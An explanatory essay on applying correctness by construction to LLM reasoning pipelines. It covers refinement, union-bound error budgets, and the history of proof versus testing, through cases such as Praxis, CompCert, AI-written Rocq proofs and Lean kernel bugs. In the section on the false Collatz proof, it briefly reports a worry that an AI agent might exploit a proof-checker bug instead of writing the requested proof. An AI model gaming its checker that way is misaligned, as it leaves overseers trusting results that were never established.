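# Can correctness by construction be applied to language-model reasoning pipelines?

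## What correctness by construction is, and what a reasoning pipeline is

Correctness by construction is a way of developing software. The programmer starts from a precise statement of what the program must do and turns it into working code in small steps, showing at each step that the new version still does everything the old one had to do. The programmer builds the argument that the program is correct while writing it, so nobody has to correct it through testing afterwards. Computer scientists developed the method from the late 1960s on, in opposition to the far more common practice of writing a program first and then testing it.

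A reasoning pipeline is a system that answers a question or does a task through several linked calls to language models and ordinary programs. Each step is a component with its own input, output and task, and splitting the overall task into these steps is called decomposition. Any call to a model may return a wrong answer, and the wrong answer often looks ordinary. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes the typical dangerous case, in which the query runs and the numbers look plausible, but nothing supports the resulting claim. To build a pipeline the way a programmer derives a correct program, one would specify the parts and then argue that they together make a correct whole. Whether this is possible depends on one rule about combining parts. The rule is old and easy to prove, but it is hard to show that its premises hold for a pipeline.

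### Specifications, triples and refinement

A specification is a precise statement of what a program or step must deliver (its postcondition), given what it may assume (its precondition). Take the integer square root. The precondition is that $n$ is a whole number, zero or greater. The postcondition is that $r$ is a whole number with

$$r^2 \le n < (r+1)^2.$$

For $n = 10$ the only acceptable answer is 3, because $9 \le 10 < 16$. The specification contains no method for finding $r$, and it allows any behavior when $n$ is negative.

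The standard notation goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In its modern form, the Hoare triple $\{P\}\;S\;\{Q\}$ means that if $P$ holds before program $S$ starts, then $Q$ holds when $S$ finishes. *FM-Agent* (2026), a paper on verifying large systems with language models, gives the valid example $\{x>0\}\; y := x+1\; \{y>1\}$. Hoare's original version expresses partial correctness, which leaves open whether $S$ finishes, while total correctness also requires that it does.

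Refinement means replacing a specification or program with a more concrete one that does everything the first one had to do. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) defines this precisely. It writes a specification as $[\text{pre},\, \text{post}]$ and treats it as a program that a machine cannot yet run. $A \sqsubseteq B$ ("$A$ is refined by $B$") holds when $B$ satisfies every specification that $A$ satisfies. We can refine a specification by accepting more inputs or by guaranteeing a stronger result. For example, if the task is to find some position at which a value occurs in a list, a program that always finds the earliest such position is a refinement, and anyone relying on the original specification can use it without changing anything.

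### Deriving a program

Morgan and colleagues derive the integer square root by trapping the answer between two limits and closing the gap. In slightly simplified notation they begin with

$$[\,n \ge 0,\;\; r^2 \le n < (r+1)^2\,].$$

Each step below replaces something abstract with something more concrete and creates an obligation, which is a small fact the programmer must prove before going on.

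1. Add an upper limit $u$ and aim for $r^2 \le n < u^2$ with $u = r+1$. The obligation is that this new goal implies the old one. Writing $r+1$ in place of $u$ gives back the old goal exactly.
2. Split the job in two at an intermediate condition, $0 \le r < u$ and $r^2 \le n < u^2$. Call it $I$. The opening half must establish $I$; the closing half must start from $I$ and finish with both $I$ and $u = r+1$. The obligation is that the halves fit together, and they do, since one ends with the condition from which the other starts.
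3. Carry out the opening half by setting $r := 0$ and $u := n+1$. To check an assignment, put the new values into the condition it should establish. Here that gives $0 \le 0 < n+1$ and $0 \le n < (n+1)^2$, which hold for every $n \ge 0$.
4. Carry out the closing half with a loop: as long as $u \ne r+1$, shrink the gap $u - r$ while keeping $I$ true. The programmer owes two facts. When the loop stops, $I$ holds and $u = r+1$, which is the goal. And the loop does stop, because a positive whole number cannot shrink for ever.
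5. Inside the loop, let $m$ be the midpoint $(r+u) \text{ div } 2$, where "div" drops any remainder. The obligation is $r < m < u$. Since $r < u$ and the loop runs only when $u \ne r+1$, the gap is at least 2, so the midpoint falls strictly inside it.
6. If $m^2 \le n$, set $r := m$; otherwise set $u := m$. Either way $I$ must survive and the gap must shrink. In one case $m^2 \le n < u^2$, in the other $r^2 \le n < m^2$, and $m$ lies strictly between the limits, so both demands hold.

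Nothing abstract remains, and the program is:

```
r, u := 0, n + 1
while u ≠ r + 1:
    m := (r + u) div 2
    if m² ≤ n:  r := m
    else:       u := m
```

For $n = 10$ the limits $(r, u)$ run through (0, 11), (0, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5) and (3, 4), and the answer is 3.

The condition $I$ is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, thought that designing a choice between cases was reasonably straightforward but that the programmer has to invent a loop's invariant. The rules exclude wrong programs but do not guarantee a good one, because different choices yield different programs from the same specification. Kreitz, in *Derivation of a Fast Integer Square Root Algorithm*, extracts programs from proofs that every $n$ has an integer square root. Plain induction on $n$ produces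 a linear algorithm, and cleverer induction schemes produce faster ones.

### Derivation, later proof, and testing

Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes $u := n$ in step 3. The obligation becomes $0 < n$ and $n < n^2$, which fails at $n = 0$ and $n = 1$, so the derivation stops before the loop is written. If someone had instead written the same faulty program directly and tested it on ten thousand random large numbers, every test would have passed, because the program gives the right answer for every $n$ from 2 upwards. It returns 0 for $n = 1$ and never stops for $n = 0$. The passing tests don't indicate where to look for the error, though a careful tester would try 0 and 1 early from experience with such mistakes.

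Testing means running a system on chosen or sampled inputs and judging the outputs. Testing every possible input is impractical even for simple operations. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra calculated that it would take 30,000 years to test the multiplication instruction of a machine with 27-bit numbers, which has $2^{54}$ possible inputs. Sampled tests can only estimate how often a system fails on inputs like the sample. Such an estimate is of little use to someone who wants a multiplier that is always right, but it is nearly all we can get for a component that contains a language model.

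The other alternative is to prove a finished program correct. Hoare's example was a routine that divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$. He gave the routine first, then a twelve-line proof built on the invariant $x = r + y \times q$. Such a proof gives the same kind of guarantee as a derivation, but whoever writes it must find an invariant that the program's writer may never have had in mind. Runge, Bordis and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming*, argue that programs written without regard to proof tend to be poorly structured for it, which makes verifying them later tedious. They also concede that correctness by construction ties programmers to a fixed set of rules that introduce one language construct at a time, and that it needs special tools.

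Hoare's example also shows that a proof's guarantee depends on the exact property proved. If $y$ is 0, his routine subtracts 0 forever, but the proof is still valid because it establishes only partial correctness, meaning that the result is correct if the routine terminates. A derivation that also had to prove termination would have required $y > 0$ as a precondition.

Both kinds of proof depend on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not proved. In the square root example, this includes the compiler, the processor and the specification. Hoare noted that if someone proved the program, compiler and hardware correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence. He assumed that the user's intentions can be described rigorously, and guarantees for language-model systems depend far more on that assumption.

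### The law of composition

The derivation above worked on one fragment at a time, and the whole program did not need to be checked after step 6. The law that makes the method compositional allows this. Its simplest case is Hoare's rule for two statements in sequence: if $\{P\}\,S_1\,\{M\}$ and $\{M\}\,S_2\,\{Q\}$ both hold, then $\{P\}\,S_1;S_2\,\{Q\}$ holds. The two parts only need to share the condition $M$.

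For any number of parts, let $S$ be the overall specification, $S_1, \dots, S_n$ the specifications of the parts, and $F$ the way of putting parts together. Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be the actual components. Then:

$$\text{if } S \sqsubseteq F(S_1,\dots,S_n) \text{ and } S_i \sqsubseteq C_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } S \sqsubseteq F(C_1,\dots,C_n).$$

If each part refines its specification, and the specifications together entail the overall one, the whole is correct. The proof replaces each specification $S_i$ with the part $C_i$ that refines it, one at a time. Morgan and colleagues show that refining a fragment of a program refines the whole program, so each replacement preserves correctness. The full sequence does too, because a chain of refinements is itself a refinement. *QbC* (2023) extends the method to quantum programs and likewise proves, by induction on the length of the chain,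 that any concrete program derived with its rules satisfies the initial specification.

Components combined by sequencing, ordinary choice or loops can be refined in place. Morgan and colleagues also define a more general, free-standing "if" for which refinement in place can fail, and they warn that this limits its use in program development. Anyone who combines components in a new way has to prove that refinement in place still works.

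This lets different people check different components. Someone checking component 3 needs its specification and code, but can ignore how components 1 and 2 work internally. *FM-Agent* describes the same arrangement for functions in a large program, where the caller must make sure the precondition holds and may then assume the postcondition.

### A pipeline that checks a loan condition

Many loan agreements require the borrower to keep a financial ratio above a limit. Suppose a loan requires a company's operating profit to be at least 3 times its interest expense. A bank wants a system that takes the company's yearly accounts and reports whether it meets this requirement. The overall precondition is that the document is the right company's accounts for the right year, that it states both figures, and that the interest is above zero. The overall postcondition is that the answer is "met" exactly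 when operating profit is at least 3 times interest. The system can do this in three steps.

| Step | Done by | May assume | Must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | language model | the overall precondition | $a$ is the operating profit and $b$ the interest, in the same units |
| 2. Divide | ordinary program | $a$ and $b$ are those figures, and $b > 0$ | $c$ is exactly operating profit divided by interest |
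| 3. Compare | ordinary program | $c$ is that ratio | "met" if $c \ge 3$, otherwise "not met" |

With an operating profit of 12.6 million and interest of 4 million, the ratio is 3.15 and the answer is "met". Together, the steps' specifications entail the overall specification, because each step after the first may assume what the previous step must deliver and that interest is still above zero, and the last step outputs the answer the bank wants.

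Step 1 needs a model because accounts come as prose, tables and footnotes in layouts that no programmer can list in advance. A model could also do steps 2 and 3, and in many systems it does. Zhang considers this a design defect because it gives the model a job it cannot do reliably. Part of the evidence comes from a study by Li and colleagues of models that choose actions inside agent loops. Most wrong actions followed a correct reading of the facts. Where the facts settled the action, models were about 20 percentage points less accurate at choosing the action than at reading the facts. This gap closed when ordinary code worked out the action from the model's own factual answers, but giving the same answers back to the model closed less of it. Zhang adds that the study did not cover arithmetic, so it applies to step 2 only by analogy. Still, a program that divides two numbers exactly is easy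 to derive, so there is no reason to risk having a model do the division.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), an empirical study of model calls inside larger programs, treats such a call as a command in Hoare's sense: the program renders its state into a prompt, and the model's reply is the result. The study grades each constraint on a call by how firmly the program enforces it. In a specification for step 1, "use the figures for the whole group, not the parent company" might appear only in the prompt, with no code to verify it. Code can check the constraint "both values are numbers, and $b$ is above zero". "The model cannot approve the loan" can hold absolutely if the program never gives the model a tool for doing so.

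A pipeline can also include a checker, which is a program, proof system or model that accepts or rejects a component's output. Here, a short program might confirm that both figures appear in the document. It would reject an invented number but accept one mistakenly taken from last year's column. A checker's accepted-error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong but pass the check. If the pipeline continues only with accepted outputs, this rate matters for later steps, rather than the model's raw error rate.

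### The law when components can fail

Step 1 will never refine its specification in the strict sense, because now and then the model will misread the accounts. The law has a probabilistic form for this case. Let the per-step error rate of component $i$, the probability that it gives a wrong output on a correct input, be at most $e_i$. If the specifications compose as before, then

$$\Pr[\text{the whole fails}] \;\le\; e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n.$$

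For the proof, let $B_i$ be the event that component $i$ receives a correct input and returns a wrong output. Suppose no $B_i$ occurs in a run. Component 1 receives a correct input, by the overall precondition, so its output is correct. That makes the input of component 2 correct, and the same reasoning applies to each later component. The final answer is then correct because the specifications entail it. So whenever the pipeline fails, at least one $B_i$ has occurred. By the union bound, the probability that at least one $B_i$ occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, since the sum counts any overlap more than once. Each $B_i$ has probability at most $e_i$, so the pipeline fails with probability at most the sum of the $e_i$.

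The proof does not multiply probabilities, so it does not need to assume that the components fail independently. If a pipeline has 20 steps, each with an error rate of 1%, it fails at most 20% of the time. With independent errors the figure would be $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18.2%, so the bound without the assumption is less than two percentage points higher. Errors may also be correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would by chance. If every component, tested alone, fails on the same 1% of companies, the pipeline fails only on that 1%. The 20% bound still holds in that case, but it is very loose.

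Suppose the model in the loan pipeline misreads 2% of accounts. Steps 2 and 3 are exact programs with $e_2 = e_3 = 0$, so at most 2% of the bank's answers are wrong. If a model did all three steps with a 2% error rate at each, the bound would be 6%.

The same sum appears as a formal rule in *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016), which presents a version of Hoare's logic for programs that use random numbers. Each triple includes a number $\beta$, an upper bound on the probability that the program misses the postcondition. Running two commands in sequence adds their bounds, and a loop of $k$ passes has $k$ times the bound for one pass. So a programmer can derive a program that is allowed to fail occasionally, and track the bound on its failure probability during the derivation.

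But their setting is easier than a language-model pipeline in two ways. First, the designer deliberately added the randomness in their examples from a distribution with a known formula, so $\beta$ can be proved, whereas for a model it has to be measured. Second, their guarantee holds for every starting state that satisfies the precondition. A model may read one company's accounts correctly almost every time and another's wrongly almost every time, in which case 2% is only an average, and it has to be taken over the companies this bank will actually examine. Zhang similarly distinguishes certificates for a single output from statistical statements about a population of requests, and warns that people who mix them claim too much. A 2% bound applies to the bank's answers as a whole and doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

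The sum also quickly stops being a useful bound. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that without any assumption about dependence, the reliability that can be certified for $m$ components from their individual reliabilities is zero once their average falls below $1 - 1/m$. That threshold is 75% for four components and 95% for twenty. Twenty steps that each fail 5% of the time give a bound of 100% on the chance of failure, which is no information. Dijkstra made a related point about ordinary software in *Structured programming* (1969). If each of $N$ components is right with probability $p$, the whole program works with probability at most $p^N$, so a large program needs components that are almost certainly right. Dijkstra's $p$ was the chance that a programmer had written a component correctly, which was settled once the component was written,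 and a proof could push it close to 1. A model can make a new error on every call, and deriving the surrounding program does not lower that error rate.

### Three premises

The law's guarantee therefore holds only if certain named assumptions are true. One is that every component has a precondition and a postcondition precise enough to settle whether an output is wrong. Division has both, but "operating profit" may not, since accounts can show it before and after exceptional items, and someone then has to check the loan agreement to learn which figure counts. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that the older contract methods do not transfer directly to agents, partly because a prompt specifies an agent's task.

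The error rates must also be small and known. If a bank tolerates 10% wrong answers from a pipeline of 20 equally reliable steps, it can allow each step an error rate of 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that one step meets that rate takes about 600 independent test cases, drawn from realistic inputs, with no errors.

Finally, the components' specifications must together imply the specification of the whole pipeline. Suppose step 2 must round the ratio to one decimal place. A company with an operating profit of 11.84 million and interest of 4 million has a ratio of 2.96. Step 2 correctly returns 3.0 and step 3 correctly reports "met", but the company is in breach of its loan. The answer is wrong even though every component has satisfied its specification and every $e_i$ is zero.

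## The dispute in software engineering between deriving programs and testing them

Software engineers have argued since the late 1960s about whether to derive programs or test them. Testing became the usual practice, and nearly all the software in use reached its present state because people ran it, saw it fail and repaired it. A minority continued to prefer proof, and language models have recently made proofs much easier to write. The argument matters for reasoning pipelines because the two camps together produced good evidence about where errors occur when someone has proved one part of a system and only trusts the rest.

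### Dijkstra, Back and Morgan

Dijkstra's best-known remark on the subject, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), is that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One reason is the number of possible inputs, as his multiplier calculation shows. Another reason, which people quote less often, is that testing treats a program as a black box, and the only complete evidence about a black box is a run on every input. A short argument can cover infinitely many runs only if it uses the program's internal structure, as one loop invariant covers the square root of every $n$. Dijkstra therefore wanted programs whose structure supports such an argument, and he thought badly of programs that merely happened to work.

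In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra argued that a program and its proof should be developed together, because proving a finished program only adds to the programmer's burden. He also expected this to save money, because programmers spent most of their time debugging and would not have to remove bugs they had never introduced. The lecture contains no data for this empirical claim.

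Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan supplied the theory of refinement. Back's doctoral thesis at Helsinki (1978) defined when a refinement step is correct, using Dijkstra's calculus, which works backwards from a desired result to the condition that guarantees it. Morgan turned refinement into a textbook method in *Programming from Specifications* (1990). As in the square root derivation, each step has its own small proof obligation, so a mistake is confined to the step where somebody made it. Refinement doesn't check the initial specification, so if that misstates what the customer wanted, the finished program will follow the misstatement.

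### Praxis and its defect rates

The industrial evidence that advocates usually cite comes from Praxis, a British company that built critical software and sold it with a warranty. Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman described its process in *IEEE Software* in 2002, using a system that issues security certificates for smart cards as their example. Hall (2007), in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, reduces the process to two rules: avoid introducing errors, and remove any that get in as soon as possible. Engineers write the specification in Z, a notation with an exact meaning that forces them to consider every case, including the error cases that informal descriptions tend to omit. They can describe the system's parallel processes in a second formal notation and write code in SPARK, a language whose annotations a tool can analyze. They check the output of each stage before building on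 it.

This is quite different from Morgan's method, although it has the same name. Hall doubts that refinement describes real design at all. Refinement assumes that the program perfectly reflects the specification, but realistic specifications are idealizations. It also assumes that the system has roughly the same structure as its specification, when in practice one operation in the specification may be spread over several machines running bought-in products with badly documented interfaces. Hall knew of no practical refinement method for that situation. Praxis kept the small steps and early checks, and used proof only where the benefit seemed to justify the expense.

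Hall reports 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code in the system Praxis delivered. He compares this with averages from a book by Capers Jones, which groups organizations by the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how disciplined their development process is. The averages range from 7.50 at the lowest level to 1.05 at the highest, which is still about 26 times Praxis's rate.

The figure of 0.04 faults per thousand lines comes from Hall and Chapman's count of faults found in the first year after the customer accepted the system. There were four, in about 100,000 lines. The count includes only faults that someone noticed, so it depends on how hard the customer used the system. With so few faults, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.1, though even 0.1 is a tenth of the best comparison figure. The comparison is a bigger worry, because Jones's averages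 cover other kinds of software and other customers, and nobody built the smart-card system both ways. Other Praxis projects between 1992 and 2003 had rates of up to 0.75, which makes a lucky one-off unlikely, but the figures can't separate the effect of formal notation from the effect of good engineers working under a warranty.

Hall's breakdown of the errors by stage is more informative than the headline rate. For errors that the team made in the specification, it looks like this:

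| Stage at which the team removed the error | Specification errors removed |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 57 |
| Design | 14 |
| Coding | 38 |
| Developer's tests | 23 |
| Customer's tests | 4 |
| Operation | 1 |

Of these 137 errors, 109 were removed before anyone ran a test, as the method intended. Tests caught another 27, a fifth of the total, in a project whose leaders were committed to not relying on tests. A proof that the code met the specification would not have removed any of these errors, because the specification itself was wrong.

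So the advocates kept testing and disputed only what tests are for. In a later statement of the method's principles, Hall (2019) says that programmers should use tests to confirm that the software works, not to debug it, and recommends deriving the test cases systematically from the specification. He is harsher about proof than many opponents of formal methods are. In his 2007 article, he writes that "proof is no more a guarantee of correctness than testing" and calls "proving programs correct" an impossible goal that would make a negligible difference, because the earlier stages determine the quality of the software. Dijkstra would have accepted very little of this. The two men agreed that programmers should prevent errors early, but Hall's evidence supports careful specification and prompt checking far more than it supports formal derivation.

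### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the most famous attack on program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians rarely write out a formal derivation to convince themselves of a theorem. Instead, a mathematician explains the proof to colleagues and publishes it, and other people look for holes, simplify the argument and use the result in their own work, where a false theorem tends to cause trouble sooner or later. Mathematicians gain confidence in a proof as it survives this process, which many published proofs do not. Proofs that programs are correct don't get this attention because they are long, shallow and dull. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people therefore cannot have the same confidence in program proofs as in mathematical ones.

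They also objected that the specification of a real system is long, full of arbitrary detail and constantly changing, so a proof shows only that the program matches a specification that may itself be wrong. And they denied that proofs of small algorithms would lead to proofs of large systems, because proving a sorting routine correct does little to help prove a billing system correct. Dijkstra had seen an earlier version of the paper and dismissed it in a note titled *A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages*.

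The argument about readers is weaker if a computer program can check a proof line by line, because people then need only to read the statement being proved and to have grounds for trusting the checker. In 1979 this was mostly a hope, because the available tools could not handle programs of a realistic size. Better tools do not weaken the objection about specifications.

James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raised a different problem. One can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and its behavior is an empirical matter. A proof can therefore establish how an ideal machine would behave, but only observation can support the belief that a real machine behaves the same way. Several computer scientists wrote angry letters to the journal, many of them to complain that nobody in the field believed otherwise.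 In 1969, Hoare had already listed the compiler and the hardware among the things left to trust. The two sides largely agreed on the facts. Fetzer was right that "proved correct" is a misleading phrase for a running system, and his critics were right that a proof relative to a model of the machine is still worth having if the model is good.

Practitioners tended to worry more about change and cost. In the loan pipeline from the last section, if the bank raises the required ratio from 3 to 3.5, someone changes one number in one specification and repeats one small proof. If the bank switches to measuring profit before depreciation, the new definition changes the overall specification and what the first two steps must deliver, and someone has to redo the argument that the steps fit together. A team that relies on tests also has to change its tests, but it can release a partly correct version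 in the meantime, which many businesses prefer.

The team that proved the seL4 operating-system kernel correct in 2009 spent roughly 20 person-years on fewer than 10,000 lines of C. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the makers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. These figures don't contradict Hall's claim that Praxis's method costs no more than ordinary development, since Praxis proved selectively and CompCert's developers set out to prove nearly everything. Few customers outside fields such as aviation and defense would pay for proof on CompCert's scale.

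### Random tests on proved software

For decades the two sides argued mostly from examples that suited them. Then researchers began heavily testing software that others had proved correct.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues presented Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the outputs. When the results disagreed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

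CompCert was among them, and its bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the C source and translates it into the form that the proved stages work on. Another came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number that fits into one instruction. The compiler could therefore produce instructions that do not exist, and the assembler rejected them. The researchers found no bugs in the middle stages, where the other compilers had many of theirs. After CompCert's developers made repairs, the researchers spent about six years of processor time on testing and found no further case of wrong code.

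This is better evidence than Praxis's defect rates, because the same tests ran on proved and unproved compilers doing the same job. But CompCert optimizes less aggressively than its big competitors, so there is less room for bugs. That may explain part of the difference, but it could hardly explain a drop to zero.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, examines systems that interact more with the outside world. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when messages get lost and machines crash. The researchers tested and read the code of three systems whose developers had proved the core protocols correct, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some undermined the proofs themselves. They found none in the proved protocols.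 Most were where proved code meets unproved code, for instance in the thin layer that connects the protocol to the network and the disk, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers then built a testing kit aimed at these places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

In one sense the study supports the skeptics, because a server crash affects users the same way whether the fault is in verified or unverified code. But the proofs let the testers rule out parts of the system, and a test kit that covers only the boundary between verified and unverified code takes much less work than one that covers everything.

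### Language models write the proofs

By 2026 the argument that proofs take too much work was much weaker. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) gives several reasons for the new interest in proof. AI agents write programs that no person fully understands, so some other assurance is needed, and the same agents make proofs faster to produce. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) calls writing proof scripts one of the best uses of a language model. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

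The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the company Theorem. It started from the existing fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs on open-source libraries. In a fuzz test, a small program called a harness passes a string of bytes to the library, and a fuzzer runs the harness on enormous numbers of random or mutated strings while checking for crashes. The researchers turned what each harness was supposed to do into a statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The model Claude then wrote a formal proof of the statement, and the Rocq proof system checked it with its kernel, the small central program that decides whether a proof is valid.

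EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, after a few weeks of work. The tests and the proofs concern the same property, so they are unusually easy to compare. A fuzzer tries perhaps billions of inputs, while each proof covers every possible input under 64 MB, a number with more than 150 million digits.

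The proofs also exposed errors that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article on the project, reports hundreds of them, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Most of the guarantee's limits come from the model of the machine. The researchers treated each program as a single-threaded binary with all its libraries built in, running with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor under a simplified Linux. The proof doesn't cover threads, dynamically loaded libraries or hardware faults. Because it concerns compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, which is an advantage over most earlier work. But most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor, so they run a different binary from the one Claude proved safe. Claude also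 had to repair some libraries first, and in those cases the proof applies to the repaired version. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, so the 239 are the successes and presumably include the easier cases.

The property is also weak. A decompression library that returned garbage for every file would satisfy it as long as it exited normally. The project had fewer examples of stronger properties. OpenNET describes a proof that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to its published standard. It also describes an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining programs, about 850, were known edge cases.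 The researchers needed these tests because CPython has no official formal specification, so someone had to write down what it does, and no proof could show that this description was correct.

Anthropic's result is a problem for Dijkstra as well as for his opponents. He and Hall held that it is far easier to prove a program designed for proof than to analyze one that someone hacked together, and this may still be true. But programmers wrote the OSS-Fuzz libraries without any thought of proof, and Claude still proved properties of them. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, which no company would pay people to write. If a model does the work in a few weeks, the extra labor of proving a badly structured program is no longer decisive, and derivation loses one of its main advantages over proving the program afterwards.

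De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody reads such proofs. OpenNET puts their total length at about 180 million lines, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion. Trust in them depends entirely on the kernel that checks them and on the statements they prove.

### A proved library under attack

A smaller experiment from April 2026 tested a single program, lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files. Ten AI agents had written it in the language of the Lean proof system, together with proofs that it works. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back exactly the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had been proved correct, then had a Claude agent attack it.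 The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completed 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modeled on past vulnerabilities in the zlib library.

It found two bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of archive files. The developers had proved no theorems about this part. The header of a 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip requests that much memory without checking the number, then crashes. An ordinary unzip program first compares the number with the size of the file.

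The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes. A 64-bit computer calculates this size modulo $2^{64}$, so if a file header sets $n$ to $2^{64}-1$, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and any proof about a Lean program had relied on the assumption that it did not exist.

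The agent found no memory errors in the proved code. kirancodes calls this the remarkable result, but it is weaker than it looks because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, with or without theorems, and the fuzzing mainly targeted crashes and memory errors. A similar Lean library without proofs might have done nearly as well. The theorems add a guarantee that the decompressed data is correct, which the experiment hardly tested. One of the two bugs was in unproved code, and the other was in the foundation that everybody had assumed was correct. These locations are more instructive than the lack of memory errors, since they match what Yang and Fonseca found.

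### A false proof that passed the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that another programmer had written in a different language.

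In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains a bug in Lean's kernel. When a definition of a data type contains another data type nested inside it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type and checks that instead. Any parameters that play no part in the original type's contents vanish from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked them. A meaningless expression could go unnoticed there and be used to build a proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Since everything follows from a false statement in logic, the same method could prove any theorem.

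The bug had no effect on ordinary users, because the part of Lean that reads normal input also checks these parameters. An attacker had to send the definition directly to the kernel. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix one hour later. According to de Moura, the error was in the program, not in the logical theory behind it.

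The failure of the second checker is more disturbing. nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, as the release note from Lean (2026) confirms, but it had an unrelated one, which its developers had repaired only about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof placed in the spot that Lean never inspected an expression that the older nanoda happened to accept. De Moura concludes that a second checker still works, since the attack needed two different bugs at once, provided that users keep both programs up to date. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed. He has worked on proof systems for decades and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an unsound proof that had passed a system's own kernel. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start when the first one breaks down. (How far separately written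 programs fail together is a question of its own, which matters even more for language models.)

AI probably affected the timing. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few such bugs in Lean for many years, then found several in a short burst in 2026, when models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might look for a kernel bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent do so without instructions. Still, Kleppmann's point that a model may write nonsense relies on the checker being right even for inputs that nobody would write in good faith. That is a harder requirement than the one Lean's kernel had to meet when its users were mathematicians trying to prove true things.

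Lean's developers responded with more proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people checking it turned to con-leche. But con-leche's own proof is checked by the official Lean kernel. That proof also assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and that the compiler and runtime behind con-leche work properly. To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation refines con-leche's checking algorithm. This helps because the Rust compiler is unlikely to share a bug with Lean's compiler.

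### Where the doubt goes

Proving a system correct shifts doubt to its specification and trusted base. In CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip, the bugs that testers found were in the specification, the trusted base or code that nobody had tried to prove correct.

Shifting trust from a system to its trusted base is often worthwhile, because the base is usually much smaller and many projects share it. The same few kernels check everybody's Lean proofs, so thousands of people have a reason to look for flaws in them, and a repair made in one hour protects every user. De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never have a social process of this kind, but one does exist for the proof checkers.

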